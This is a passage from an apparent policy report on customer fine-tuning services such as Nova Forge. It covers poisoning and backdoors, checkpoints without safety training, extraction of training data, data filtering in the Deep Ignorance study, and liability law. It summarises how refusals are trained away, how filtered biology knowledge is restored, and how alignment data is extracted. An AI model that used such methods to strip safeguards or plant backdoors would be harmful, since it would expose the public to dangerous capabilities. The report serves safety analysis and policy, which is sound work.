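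Hu and colleagues favour controls on what the agent can do. A company can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and require a person to approve dangerous commands. These controls work regardless of the trigger or how the poison got in, but they don't protect against false advice that a person reads and believes. Amazon's automated abuse detection might also catch a plainly malicious command, but probably not a biased recommendation.

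For most customers, I-can't-see-it poison makes records and permissions better investments than a search of the finished model.

### Privacy and inspection

Customers often choose these services to keep their data confidential, but a provider can't screen an archive for poisoned documents without reading it. Training in the customer's own data centre, as Mistral's Forge allows, protects a hospital's patient records but also prevents the provider from seeing anything an attacker has added to them.

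The provider could supply a filter that the customer runs on its own machines, perhaps with a report that gives the number of suspicious documents but not their contents. This would help an honest customer find poison planted by an outsider or an employee, but a dishonest customer could ignore the report.

Checking the weights would reveal less private information than reading the archive. A hosting provider is well placed to use a method like Khilar's, because it has the starting checkpoint and may have clean customised models for comparison. Nova Forge customers can't make the comparison unless they can download both sets of weights. Microsoft's method poses a greater risk to confidentiality because it draws memorised text out of the model, which might include text from the customer's confidential documents. The customer would probably want to run that scan itself, or at least control who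 could see the output.

### Private and pooled models

A private model limits how far poison can spread, but the poison can still harm people outside the company. If an employee corrupted the archive behind Ericsson's code-translation model, the damage would start with Ericsson's own software and could reach its customers if faulty code went into a product. Reddit's moderation model affects a very large number of people who have no idea which data trained it. Poison that made it ignore one kind of threat could harm them without changing any other company's model.

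One contributor's poison could affect everyone who uses a pooled model. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, offers a way to limit this. Contributors train separate modules on their own data, and the modules can later be taken out of the combined model. If a hospital's module turned out to contain a backdoor, removing that module should also remove whatever the poison had taught, while the other modules stayed in use. With ordinary mixing, every document can influence the same weights, so there is no equivalent part to remove.

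Separate modules don't make poison easier to recognise, however. Before removing a poisoned module, someone would have to notice the bad behaviour and work out which module caused it. Until then, the module could affect answers for every user of the combined model. Removing it also wouldn't fix a fault in the shared model that the contributors built on.

The Nemotron Coalition, formed around NVIDIA's open models in 2026, raises the same question about what each member contributes. Members could introduce poisoned documents by contributing private training data, but not by contributing expertise or computing power. Membership alone is not evidence that a company has put its archive into a shared model. If members did pool such data, any poisoning could have wide effects, since NVIDIA offers open models for fields including finance and healthcare. Organisations that had already downloaded a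 poisoned model would keep using it until they heard about the problem and replaced their copies.

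## Intermediate checkpoints: what access to a model before safety training allows

An intermediate checkpoint gives customers, even those whose archives contain no poison, unusual access to a capable model that nobody has yet taught to refuse. They can get answers from it without any further training. Because it only continues text, it answers questions best when the user types the start of a document in which the answer would naturally come next, such as a list of questions with the earlier ones already answered.

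How far a checkpoint falls short of the finished model depends on when the provider saved it. *How2Everything* (2026) scored the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on writing step-by-step instructions. The model scored 10.4 after pretraining, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training, so the pretrained checkpoint reached less than two-fifths of the finished model's score and the mid-trained one about four-fifths. Newer models often go through much more reinforcement learning, so they may gain more from post-training than OLMo 2 did.

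The difference in safety is much larger. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave OLMo 3, the next generation, harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test. The 7-billion-parameter base model, saved just before post-training, gave harmful help 39.0% of the time, and the finished assistant did so 3.9% of the time. The test counted only answers that gave real help, so a model that rambled would also have passed, and the base model probably didn't refuse the other 61% of requests.

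### Hosted access, one checkpoint, or the whole series

People can get access to a model like this at three levels. With hosted access, as in Nova Forge, the customer trains and queries the model on the provider's servers. With a single download, the holder has one fixed set of weights. With a downloaded series of many checkpoints from the same training run, the holder can follow how the model changed.

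| | Hosted access | One download | Whole series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model and test its answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run it without the provider's filters | Not by default | Yes | Yes |
| Read and edit the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find when a behaviour arose | Only roughly | No | Yes |
| Provider can withdraw access | Yes | No | No |

Nova Forge may not fit the first column exactly, since AWS doesn't specify whether most customers can download what they have trained.

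Ai2's OLMo models are a good current example of a full series of checkpoints. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 published checkpoints for one OLMo model, saved at least every 1,000 training steps. For OLMo 3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used about 40 checkpoints from three stages of base training, starting at step 0, before the model had learned anything. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints from between the steps of post-training, along with the training data, which includes about 6 trillion tokens for pretraining. By contrast, Nova 2.0 Lite comes with two checkpoints from before safety training and none of the underlying data in readable form.

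### No refusals to remove

Someone who holds the weights saves little work by starting from a base model that hasn't been trained to refuse. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can remove the safeguards from most finished open-weight models.

Missing refusals matter more on a hosted service. To remove refusals quickly from a finished model, a customer would upload harmful requests with harmful answers, which the provider could spot by screening the data. Starting from an intermediate checkpoint, the customer could upload ordinary questions and answers and get a model that answers whatever it is asked. Nothing in that data would look suspicious, and the service's filters would be the only safeguard left.

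OLMo 3 gives some idea of what happens when a base model is trained further without safety training. Ai2 released several versions made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Latif and colleagues found that the version trained on general tasks gave harmful help 55.7% of the time, more than the base model. The mathematics version did so 35.1% of the time, the coding version 25.7%, and the version trained to follow precise instructions 10.3%. These versions differed in both data and rewards, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. But a Forge customer that started from a checkpoint without safety training, and rewarded the model only for performance on the customer's own task, would be doing something similar and couldn't assume the result would be as safe as the instruction-following version.

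### Getting the training data back out

Models memorise some of the text they train on, and users can sometimes extract it. Researchers usually count a passage as extracted only if the model reproduces at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidence. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a recent paper for counting matches as short as five words. That paper reported, on this basis, that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

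*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) is still the most direct comparison between a base model and its finished version. Roughly 0.2% to 1.4% of the output from the nine open base models tested was memorised text. ChatGPT seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model, until the researchers found a prompt that made it stop behaving like an assistant. It then emitted training data 150 times as often as under earlier attacks, and three times as often as its own base model. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages for $200. Post-training had hidden the memorised text without removing it, so a base model's higher leak rate doesn't mean that it has memorised more.

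*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured how much a base model leaks when nobody is attacking it, by checking the output of OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models against their full training data. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. In an attack that prompted the models with the opening of a real training document, the figure was 14 to 52. With no prompt, OLMo 3 reproduced more training text than it did under this attack, but most of that text was duplicated licences, code and templates.

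One of the smaller models had undergone 30 billion tokens of continued pretraining, two-thirds of it on new Danish text and one-third on the original corpus. This only modestly reduced its copying of long passages from the original data. A Forge customer's own training is therefore unlikely to erase whatever Nova memorised earlier.

Hosting alone wouldn't prevent a Forge customer from learning about Amazon's data this way. Cooper describes an experiment in which Rando and Tramèr used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make ChatGPT reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Those researchers could recognise the articles, but a customer who sampled text from a Nova checkpoint would have no copy of Amazon's private data to check it against. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing suspected training text with similar text that the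 model never saw, and the customer would struggle to collect either kind of text.

Amazon's fine-tuning data might be easier to recover, in substance if not word for word. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it generate the rest of the conversation. Many of the generated questions and answers closely matched real post-training examples, with small changes such as different numbers in a multiple-choice list. Counting only near-exact copies would have missed at least nine-tenths of these matches. They also trained a base model on data extracted this way and recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

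If a customer mixes Amazon's fine-tuning data into its own training run, the resulting model learns from those examples, so the same trick might work on it. The trick requires control over the exact tokens the model receives, which closed services normally don't give. A customer who could download the weights would have that control.

Training data is easier to extract when it is repeated, and less can be extracted after a single pass through a large dataset. *Position* (2025) argues that word-for-word leakage of pretraining data is overrated as a privacy threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. Nobody has published an extraction test on a Forge model. A determined customer could probably learn what Amazon's examples look like, and perhaps recover some of them, but not copy the whole dataset. That would mostly be a commercial loss. Leaked safety examples could show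 an attacker which requests Amazon had not covered, though they could equally help someone else build a safer model.

Sharing weights could also expose confidential information about the customer's data. *WARP* (2026) describes a method that estimates the mix of subjects in a fine-tuned model's training data from its weights alone. A drug company that shared its model's weights might reveal which research areas it had been collecting documents on.

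### Deep Ignorance: removing the knowledge instead

Filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data is one of the few safeguards an intermediate checkpoint can have. Refusal training comes later and runtime filters sit outside the model, but filtering the data before training begins affects every checkpoint.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter worked as follows:

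1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. Software checked every training document for those terms.
3. It removed any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in the later stage.

In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the later stage and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions that required them to supply the hazardous fact without a list of options, and their general ability didn't measurably decline.

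The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, in two passes. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring back any of the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Ordinary customer data can weaken a model's refusals, as the fine-tuning experiments found, but data such as maintenance logs can't teach it virology.

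The filter failed when the prompt contained the information. Filtered models answered questions about a relevant paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complemented each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such papers by itself.

Filtering also seems to limit what a model knows but not its willingness to produce harmful output. O'Brien and colleagues point to other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained on unfiltered data. A model can't deduce the properties of a particular virus from general text, but it needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

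### What a customer's own biology could undo

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* looks much like continued pretraining. It used 305 million tokens, which would be 3% of a customer's 10-billion-token corpus, or 0.3% of a 100-billion-token one. A vaccine company could easily have that much virology text and would want the model to learn it.

Estimates of how much training it takes to restore filtered knowledge vary widely. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting text is far easier than answering specialist questions, which probably explains much of the gap between their figure and the 305 million tokens of training that O'Brien and colleagues'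 models resisted.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make filtering more durable. Once every 50 steps of pretraining, they reversed the usual update on some of the removed documents, which made medical text less probable. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many, and its predictions of general text barely worsened. But a hospital training on a 10-billion-token archive would pass that amount almost immediately, after about 0.02% of the data.

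In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks such as predicting the effects of viral mutations. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79 in computing.

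They also estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. The price of the computing is plausible, since one of the original fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. But O'Brien and colleagues report that those runs didn't fully restore the knowledge, so the cost of doing that is unknown, although a run several times as long would still be cheap.

Good data is harder to obtain than computing power. Building the hazardous-biology collection and its related tests cost more than $200,000, according to figures that O'Brien and colleagues cite. That is an obstacle for a stranger who has downloaded a model's weights, but not for a biology company that has spent years collecting such data for legitimate reasons. Filtering therefore protects least against the customers whose models could be most dangerous if malicious people obtained them.

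O'Brien (2026) has since become more pessimistic, writing that the paper may have painted a "too rosy picture" of filtering. In 2025, O'Brien reasoned that a model that could use hazardous papers only when given them would add little, because an attacker who had the papers could just read them. That argument is much weaker now that agents can run experiments around the clock.

A vaccine company could still train a model on virology, but someone would need to repeat Amazon's safety tests on the customised model. The provider could also keep the hazardous material out of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a separate database that the model can consult, which takes advantage of the filter's main weakness. Maiwald and colleagues describe confining the risky knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The provider can then delete those weights from the version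 it sells to most customers and keep them in the version for approved laboratories.

### What customers and researchers gain

Early checkpoints also help people find out where a model went wrong. Latif and colleagues could do this with OLMo 3 because Ai2 had published a checkpoint after each step of post-training. They compared two branches from the same base model, one trained to answer directly ("Instruct") and one to reason at length first ("Think"). These are the shares of harmful requests that each version helped with, judged on its final answers:

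| OLMo 3 7B version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The finished Instruct model was less safe than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training, the next step, made both the Instruct and Think branches less safe. On SORRY-Bench, the reinforcement learning that followed more than reversed this decline in the Think branch, but only partly reversed it in the Instruct branch. Testing only the base and finished models would have shown a large improvement and missed the decline during preference training. Latif and colleagues used one answer per request and an AI judge, so the smallest differences may be noise, but the doubling on AILuminate is less likely to be.

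Other researchers have used OLMo 3's pretraining checkpoints to study monitoring with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that, on the 7-billion-parameter model, the error of a probe that tells true statements from false ones fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.151 at the end of pretraining, and to 0.105 after the next training stage. A company that wanted to monitor a customised model through its activations could therefore expect a probe to work less well on an early checkpoint than on a later one.

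Forge customers can't repeat the OLMo 3 comparison on Nova, because Amazon doesn't offer checkpoints from between its post-training steps. But they can save checkpoints during their own training. AWS's sample recipe for Nova 2.0 saves a copy every 10 updates and keeps five of them. A bank that tested each copy with the same harmful requests could see roughly when its model stopped refusing, then go back to the last copy that still refused instead of discarding the whole run.

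Comparing weights to find a backdoor and retraining after poisoning both require the starting checkpoint, so the customer should find out how long the provider will keep it available. If Amazon withdrew an old Nova checkpoint, a hosted customer might have to repeat its training on a different model.

Reusable checkpoints also spare researchers the expense of pretraining. Tice and colleagues avoided a pretraining run of about 20,000 GPU-hours by using the unfiltered base model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline. Few universities could afford many runs of that size.

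An intermediate checkpoint also makes it possible to train on the customer's data first and do the safety training last, which is a better order provided that someone does the safety training. This advantage is smaller if a finished model is easy to repair. Latif and colleagues made a small reasoning model significantly safer with only 30 training prompts, and it kept most of its mathematical ability. They haven't shown that the repair works broadly, and they used the same AI judge to score both the training and the test.

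An early checkpoint could help outside evaluators measure knowledge that the finished model's refusals obscure. When a finished model declines to explain how a toxin works, a tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. A checkpoint that has never been trained to refuse gives a cleaner measure, once the tester has trained it to answer questions properly. Hosted access would be enough if the provider switched off its filters for the test. Amazon's published weapons evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite seems to have included the safeguards, so testing the early checkpoint would provide missing evidence about the model's underlying knowledge.

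### Do hosted checkpoints add anything to open ones?

Selling supervised access to Nova 2.0 Lite before its safety training probably adds little risk, since anyone can already download a base model with no safety training. Amazon judged the finished model to be below its danger thresholds. Forge applicants also have to get approval, pay, and work under AWS's filters and abuse detection, so a person planning an attack would have good reasons to choose an open model instead.

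The open alternatives are also strong. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported in October that a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of AI ability, and that Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 4 November. Moonshot said it had first reduced the model's hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). O'Brien thinks the published results of that effort look weak.

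Kimi K3.1 Pro is a finished model, not a base checkpoint, but an attacker who only wants a model that complies can train the refusals away. Retraining a model with 3 trillion parameters takes a great deal of hardware. A hosted service could help a misuser by supplying the computers, the recipes and the provider's data, but it would also leave a record of who had used them.

The argument from open models gets weaker as the hosted checkpoint gets stronger. Suppose a provider's finished model could guide a novice through making a weapon, only its refusals and filters prevented this, and no open model could yet offer the same help. An early checkpoint would lack the refusals, and a customer's specialist data could add to an already dangerous ability. Before selling access to such a checkpoint, the provider should train it to answer questions, turn off the filters, and measure how much harm it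 could do. If it could do more harm than the best open model, the existence of open models doesn't justify selling access to it.

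## Law and contracts: who answers for a modified model

If a customised model harms someone, the contract between the provider and the customer determines how the two split the cost. Regulators and injured people aren't party to that contract, so whom they can pursue depends on laws written mostly with finished models in mind.

### What Amazon's contract leaves with the customer

AWS calls safety "a shared responsibility" and warns that continued pretraining can affect the safety and fairness of the new model. The customer is responsible for testing the whole application and deciding whether the results are good enough, and also bears most of the financial risk under the contract.

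Under the standard AWS Customer Agreement (2026), AWS provides its services "as is" and doesn't promise that they are fit for any purpose. If a faulty model costs the customer money, AWS owes at most what the customer paid for that service in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits. If an outsider sues AWS over something the customer did with the service, the customer must defend AWS and cover its losses under an indemnity that has no cap.

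Suppose a company pays AWS $1 million a year for training and running a model, and people harmed by that model win $20 million from AWS. The company would owe AWS the full $20 million. If the company paid the victims itself and then blamed AWS, it could recover at most $1 million. The law may override these limits in some places, and large customers can negotiate better terms, but smaller ones usually get the standard contract.

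Under the AWS Service Terms of May 2026, if someone claims that a Nova Forge model's output infringes their copyright or other intellectual property, AWS will defend the customer and pay any final judgment, without a cap. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that Nova Forge models were still covered in August. But AWS doesn't have to pay if the infringement wouldn't have happened without the customisation, or if the customer's own data infringed. Every Forge model is customised, so the promise mainly covers infringement that comes from Amazon's original training. When Amazon's data and the customer's have been blended in training, it may be hard to prove which caused the infringement.

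AWS makes no similar promise about a model that gives dangerous advice, stops refusing harmful requests or contains a backdoor. Its Service Terms also prohibit using its AI services in hazardous environments or critical systems where failure could cause serious injury. Customers may use the services to support healthcare but may not rely on them alone for clinical decisions, and the customer is responsible for any resulting liability.

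AWS promises on its product page that "Every model you build stays yours". In the contract, AWS gives the customer exclusive use of the model and agrees not to access it except to run the service or obey the law. AWS also forbids customers to extract model weights or reproduce training data from its AI services, which include Forge. A customer who tried to recover memorised Amazon training data from a Nova checkpoint would therefore break the contract. The ban doesn't settle whether customers may download files that AWS itself delivers to their storage.

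### What Mistral's contract leaves with the customer

Mistral is more explicit about AI law. In Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), the company accepts that it is the legal provider of its own models but not of any product that results from a customer's modification. This applies even to modifications made on the customer's behalf, which could matter when Mistral's researchers work alongside the customer's team. Mistral has since revised these terms, and the September 2026 changes mostly concerned wording and connections to other companies' software, according to ConductAtlas' *mistral ai additional product terms* (2026).

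Mistral also agrees to help customers meet their own legal duties. It will normally answer a precise request for information about a model's abilities and limits within 14 days, although it can withhold trade secrets. If a customer uses a model that EU law classifies as a systemic risk, the customer must report serious incidents to Mistral within 48 hours and cooperate with safety measures. Mistral applies the same AI-law terms to models that customers run on their own machines (Mistral AI, 2026), where it could otherwise easily miss an incident.

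The table below compares the main losses. Mistral's column combines its general commercial terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *mistral ai commercial terms* (2026), with Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which cover sales through cloud companies and resellers. Neither set of terms is specific to Mistral's Forge, whose customers may have separate contracts.

| Loss | AWS | Mistral |
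| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer loses money because the model is faulty | Capped at 12 months' fees | Capped at 12 months' fees |
| An outsider sues the provider over the customer's product | Customer pays | Customer pays when the product was sold through a partner |
| An outsider claims that the model or its output infringes intellectual property | AWS pays, unless the customisation or the customer's data was the cause | Mistral pays for its own products, but not for modifications by others |
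| Someone is killed or injured through the provider's negligence | Capped only as far as the law allows | No cap in the partner terms |

Under the partner terms, a customer that switches off Mistral's output filters is solely responsible for what the model then produces. Even a customer that holds the weights must stop using its customised models when the agreement ends and destroy every copy within seven days. A company that wants lasting control should negotiate this point or start from a model with a permissive open licence.

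A contract cannot settle who counts as the provider under EU law. Mistral can require a customer to accept that role, but a regulator could still disagree.

### When a customer becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on whoever provides a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, a language model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (individual additions and multiplications). Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model also poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

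The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published that July. A customer becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Fallback thresholds apply if the customer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it:

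| What the customer knows | Computing that makes it a provider |
| --- | --- |
| The original model took *C* operations | More than *C* / 3 |
| Original figure unknown, model has systemic risk | More than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Original figure unknown, other general-purpose model | More than about 3.3 × 10²² |

The Commission doesn't appear to have changed these thresholds in 2026. It gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

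### A worked example

A common estimate of training compute is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

The model needs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, the customer's training would compare with the thresholds like this:

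| Customer's training | Computing | Over a third of a 10²⁵ original? | Over the lower fallback? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²¹ | No | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²² | No | No |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | No | Yes |

The customer would cross the lower fallback threshold after training on about 185 billion tokens. To reach a third of the training compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP original model, it would need about 18.5 trillion tokens, which is more text than almost any company could assemble.

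The fallback can produce an odd result. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just under the level for systemic risk. If the provider discloses this, the customer's threshold is 3 × 10²⁴. If the provider doesn't, and the customer can't estimate it, the threshold is 3.3 × 10²², about 90 times lower. A trillion-token run would then make the customer a provider only because it didn't know how much compute the original training used. In its training guide, AWS describes Nova's original training only as "trillions" of tokens, so it could reduce uncertainty for its largest European customers by giving them a figure.

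A customer that doesn't know how many parameters Nova has can still use the hardware to estimate how much computing its fine-tuning takes. AWS asks for at least four servers to fine-tune Nova 2.0 Lite, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a plausible rate for large training runs, the 32 chips would take about a month to reach the lower fallback, far longer than ordinary fine-tuning jobs run.

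### Who did the modifying?

These thresholds apply only to customers and other outside companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, legally counts as part of the existing model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

When a customer trains a model on a provider's servers, it can be unclear which of them has modified it. The European Commission decides this case by case and treats control of the weights as an important factor. A company that runs Mistral's software in its own data centre would almost certainly be the modifier. On Nova Forge, the customer chooses the data and settings, but Amazon keeps the model on its systems. If the Commission decided that Amazon was the modifier, the customised model would legally still be Nova, and Amazon would keep a provider's duties for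 it no matter how long the customer trained it.

The law can apply even if a company uses a model only internally. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A bank that used a customised model only to help its staff assess loans could therefore be a provider if it crossed the threshold.

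### What the duties cover

A customer that becomes a provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission limits these duties to the modification, so the customer need only describe its own changes and data, not Amazon's. The public summary could still be awkward for a company that chose the service to keep its archive confidential.

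None of these duties requires the customer to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and protection against theft are required only for models with systemic risk. In the worked example, the customer that trained on a trillion tokens and crossed the lower fallback threshold would have more paperwork but no new obligation to test for safety.

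The Commission has sensible reasons for using computing power. A company can calculate it before training begins, and a regulator can check it against bills and server records. Using a share of the original also treats small and large models alike. When the number of parameters stays the same, the formula reduces to

customer's computing / original computing = customer's tokens / original tokens.

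The test measures how much training the customer added, not what that training changed. In the Dispatch experiment, 164 examples were enough to reverse how a model made decisions. Thomson Reuters' large model failed far more safety tests after the company edited its values, before any continued pretraining. Continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, with 17 billion active parameters, would take about 2 × 10²² operations. That is one of the largest documented customisations, and on its own it falls below even the lower fallback threshold.

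Conversely, a company could train on trillions of tokens of harmless text, restore the model's refusals afterwards, and cross the compute threshold with a model as safe as the original. The starting checkpoint would be a better warning sign, because a customer who starts from a checkpoint saved before the provider's safety training gets none of that training, however little compute the customer uses.

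Under the guidelines, the compute test is only "indicative", and the underlying question is whether the model changed significantly. The Commission could therefore argue that a short training run that removed a dangerous model's refusals had changed the model's systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers specifically when they pass the one-third compute threshold, so a customer below it would have a good counterargument.

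The Commission also argues that the customer should take over responsibility when a modification exceeds the threshold, because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how it will change systemic risk. Below the threshold, the customer doesn't take over, though an original provider that never reads the customer's private archive may be no better at foreseeing the effect of a much smaller training run. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider must still assess the risks from how others might use and modify it. If the original model doesn't have systemic risk, the rules on general-purpose models require no safety assessment from either company.

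### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act regulates what companies must do before anyone is hurt, while the Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers compensation afterwards. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

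The directive explicitly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on the buyer's machine or in the cloud. Compensable harm includes death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or loss of data, unless the property or data is used only for work. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

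A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Courts look first at whether product-safety law already defines a substantial modification for that type of product. If it doesn't, the modification must meet two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
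2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard, or increases the risk.

This is a much better test of safety than the amount of computing power used, because a short training run that removes a model's refusals could meet both conditions. But it is hard to say which changes a manufacturer foresaw. Amazon designed Nova Forge so that customers could modify its models, and its documentation warns that continued pretraining can affect safety. A customer could argue that Amazon therefore foresaw this kind of change, so the modification wasn't "substantial" and Amazon is still the manufacturer. Amazon could reply that it foresaw customisation in general but not the effects of training on a particular archive.

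The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" matters just as much. Under the directive, a modification stays within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. Merely making a connection technically possible doesn't count as consent. Amazon, however, approves each customer, supplies the recipes, mixes in its own data and runs the servers, so a court might well conclude that the customised model never left its control. That argument would be much weaker against Alibaba if someone downloaded Qwen and retrained it without ever dealing with the company.

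If both companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim. The contract matters afterwards, when the company that paid tries to recover some of the money from the other.

Most people would find it hard to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's account is probable. Customers therefore have a strong reason to keep records, especially on Nova Forge, since AWS doesn't store prompts or answers from models running on SageMaker.

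No court has yet applied these rules to a customised language model. A single case could also involve two laws. A customised model put into use in 2027 could fall under the new directive, while the checkpoint it came from, if first supplied in 2025, would stay under the 1985 directive. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software.

### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws regulating the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's approach closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

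Counting later training stops a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, but it does little to bring customers under the law. A trillion-token run in the worked example would add 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or 0.18% of the threshold. Under California's definition, a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing to pass the threshold, so a hospital or bank that retrains someone else's model is not covered, even if the original model is.

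The main duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In California, they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for repeat violations.

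Selling access to an early checkpoint could trigger some of these duties. California requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before deploying it, which means making it available to others for use or modification. Access is exempt if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Lawmakers probably meant this exemption for contractors and testers, but a provider might argue that a customer's training counts as development.

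The threshold excludes even some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. So even a leading model whose early checkpoints a provider sells could fall below the threshold. Amazon hasn't published how many operations it used to train Nova, so outsiders can't tell whether these laws cover it. If they don't, Amazon's safety framework is voluntary.

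Both laws were written for catastrophes, rather than for cases such as a customised model giving one person bad advice. In California, a catastrophe means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons or a major cyberattack.

### A hospital chatbot

Suppose a private hospital in France uses Nova Forge to train an intermediate checkpoint on 10 billion tokens of clinical notes. It then fine-tunes the model on patients' questions and launches a chatbot in January 2027. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The combination can cause serious bleeding, but the chatbot says ibuprofen is safe. The patient takes it and ends up in intensive care.

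Under the standard contract, the hospital bears almost the whole loss. AWS warned that its AI services aren't meant to be used alone for clinical decisions, and it made the hospital responsible for testing. If the patient sued AWS, the hospital would have to cover AWS's costs. The intellectual-property promise wouldn't help, because the patient's claim isn't about copyright.

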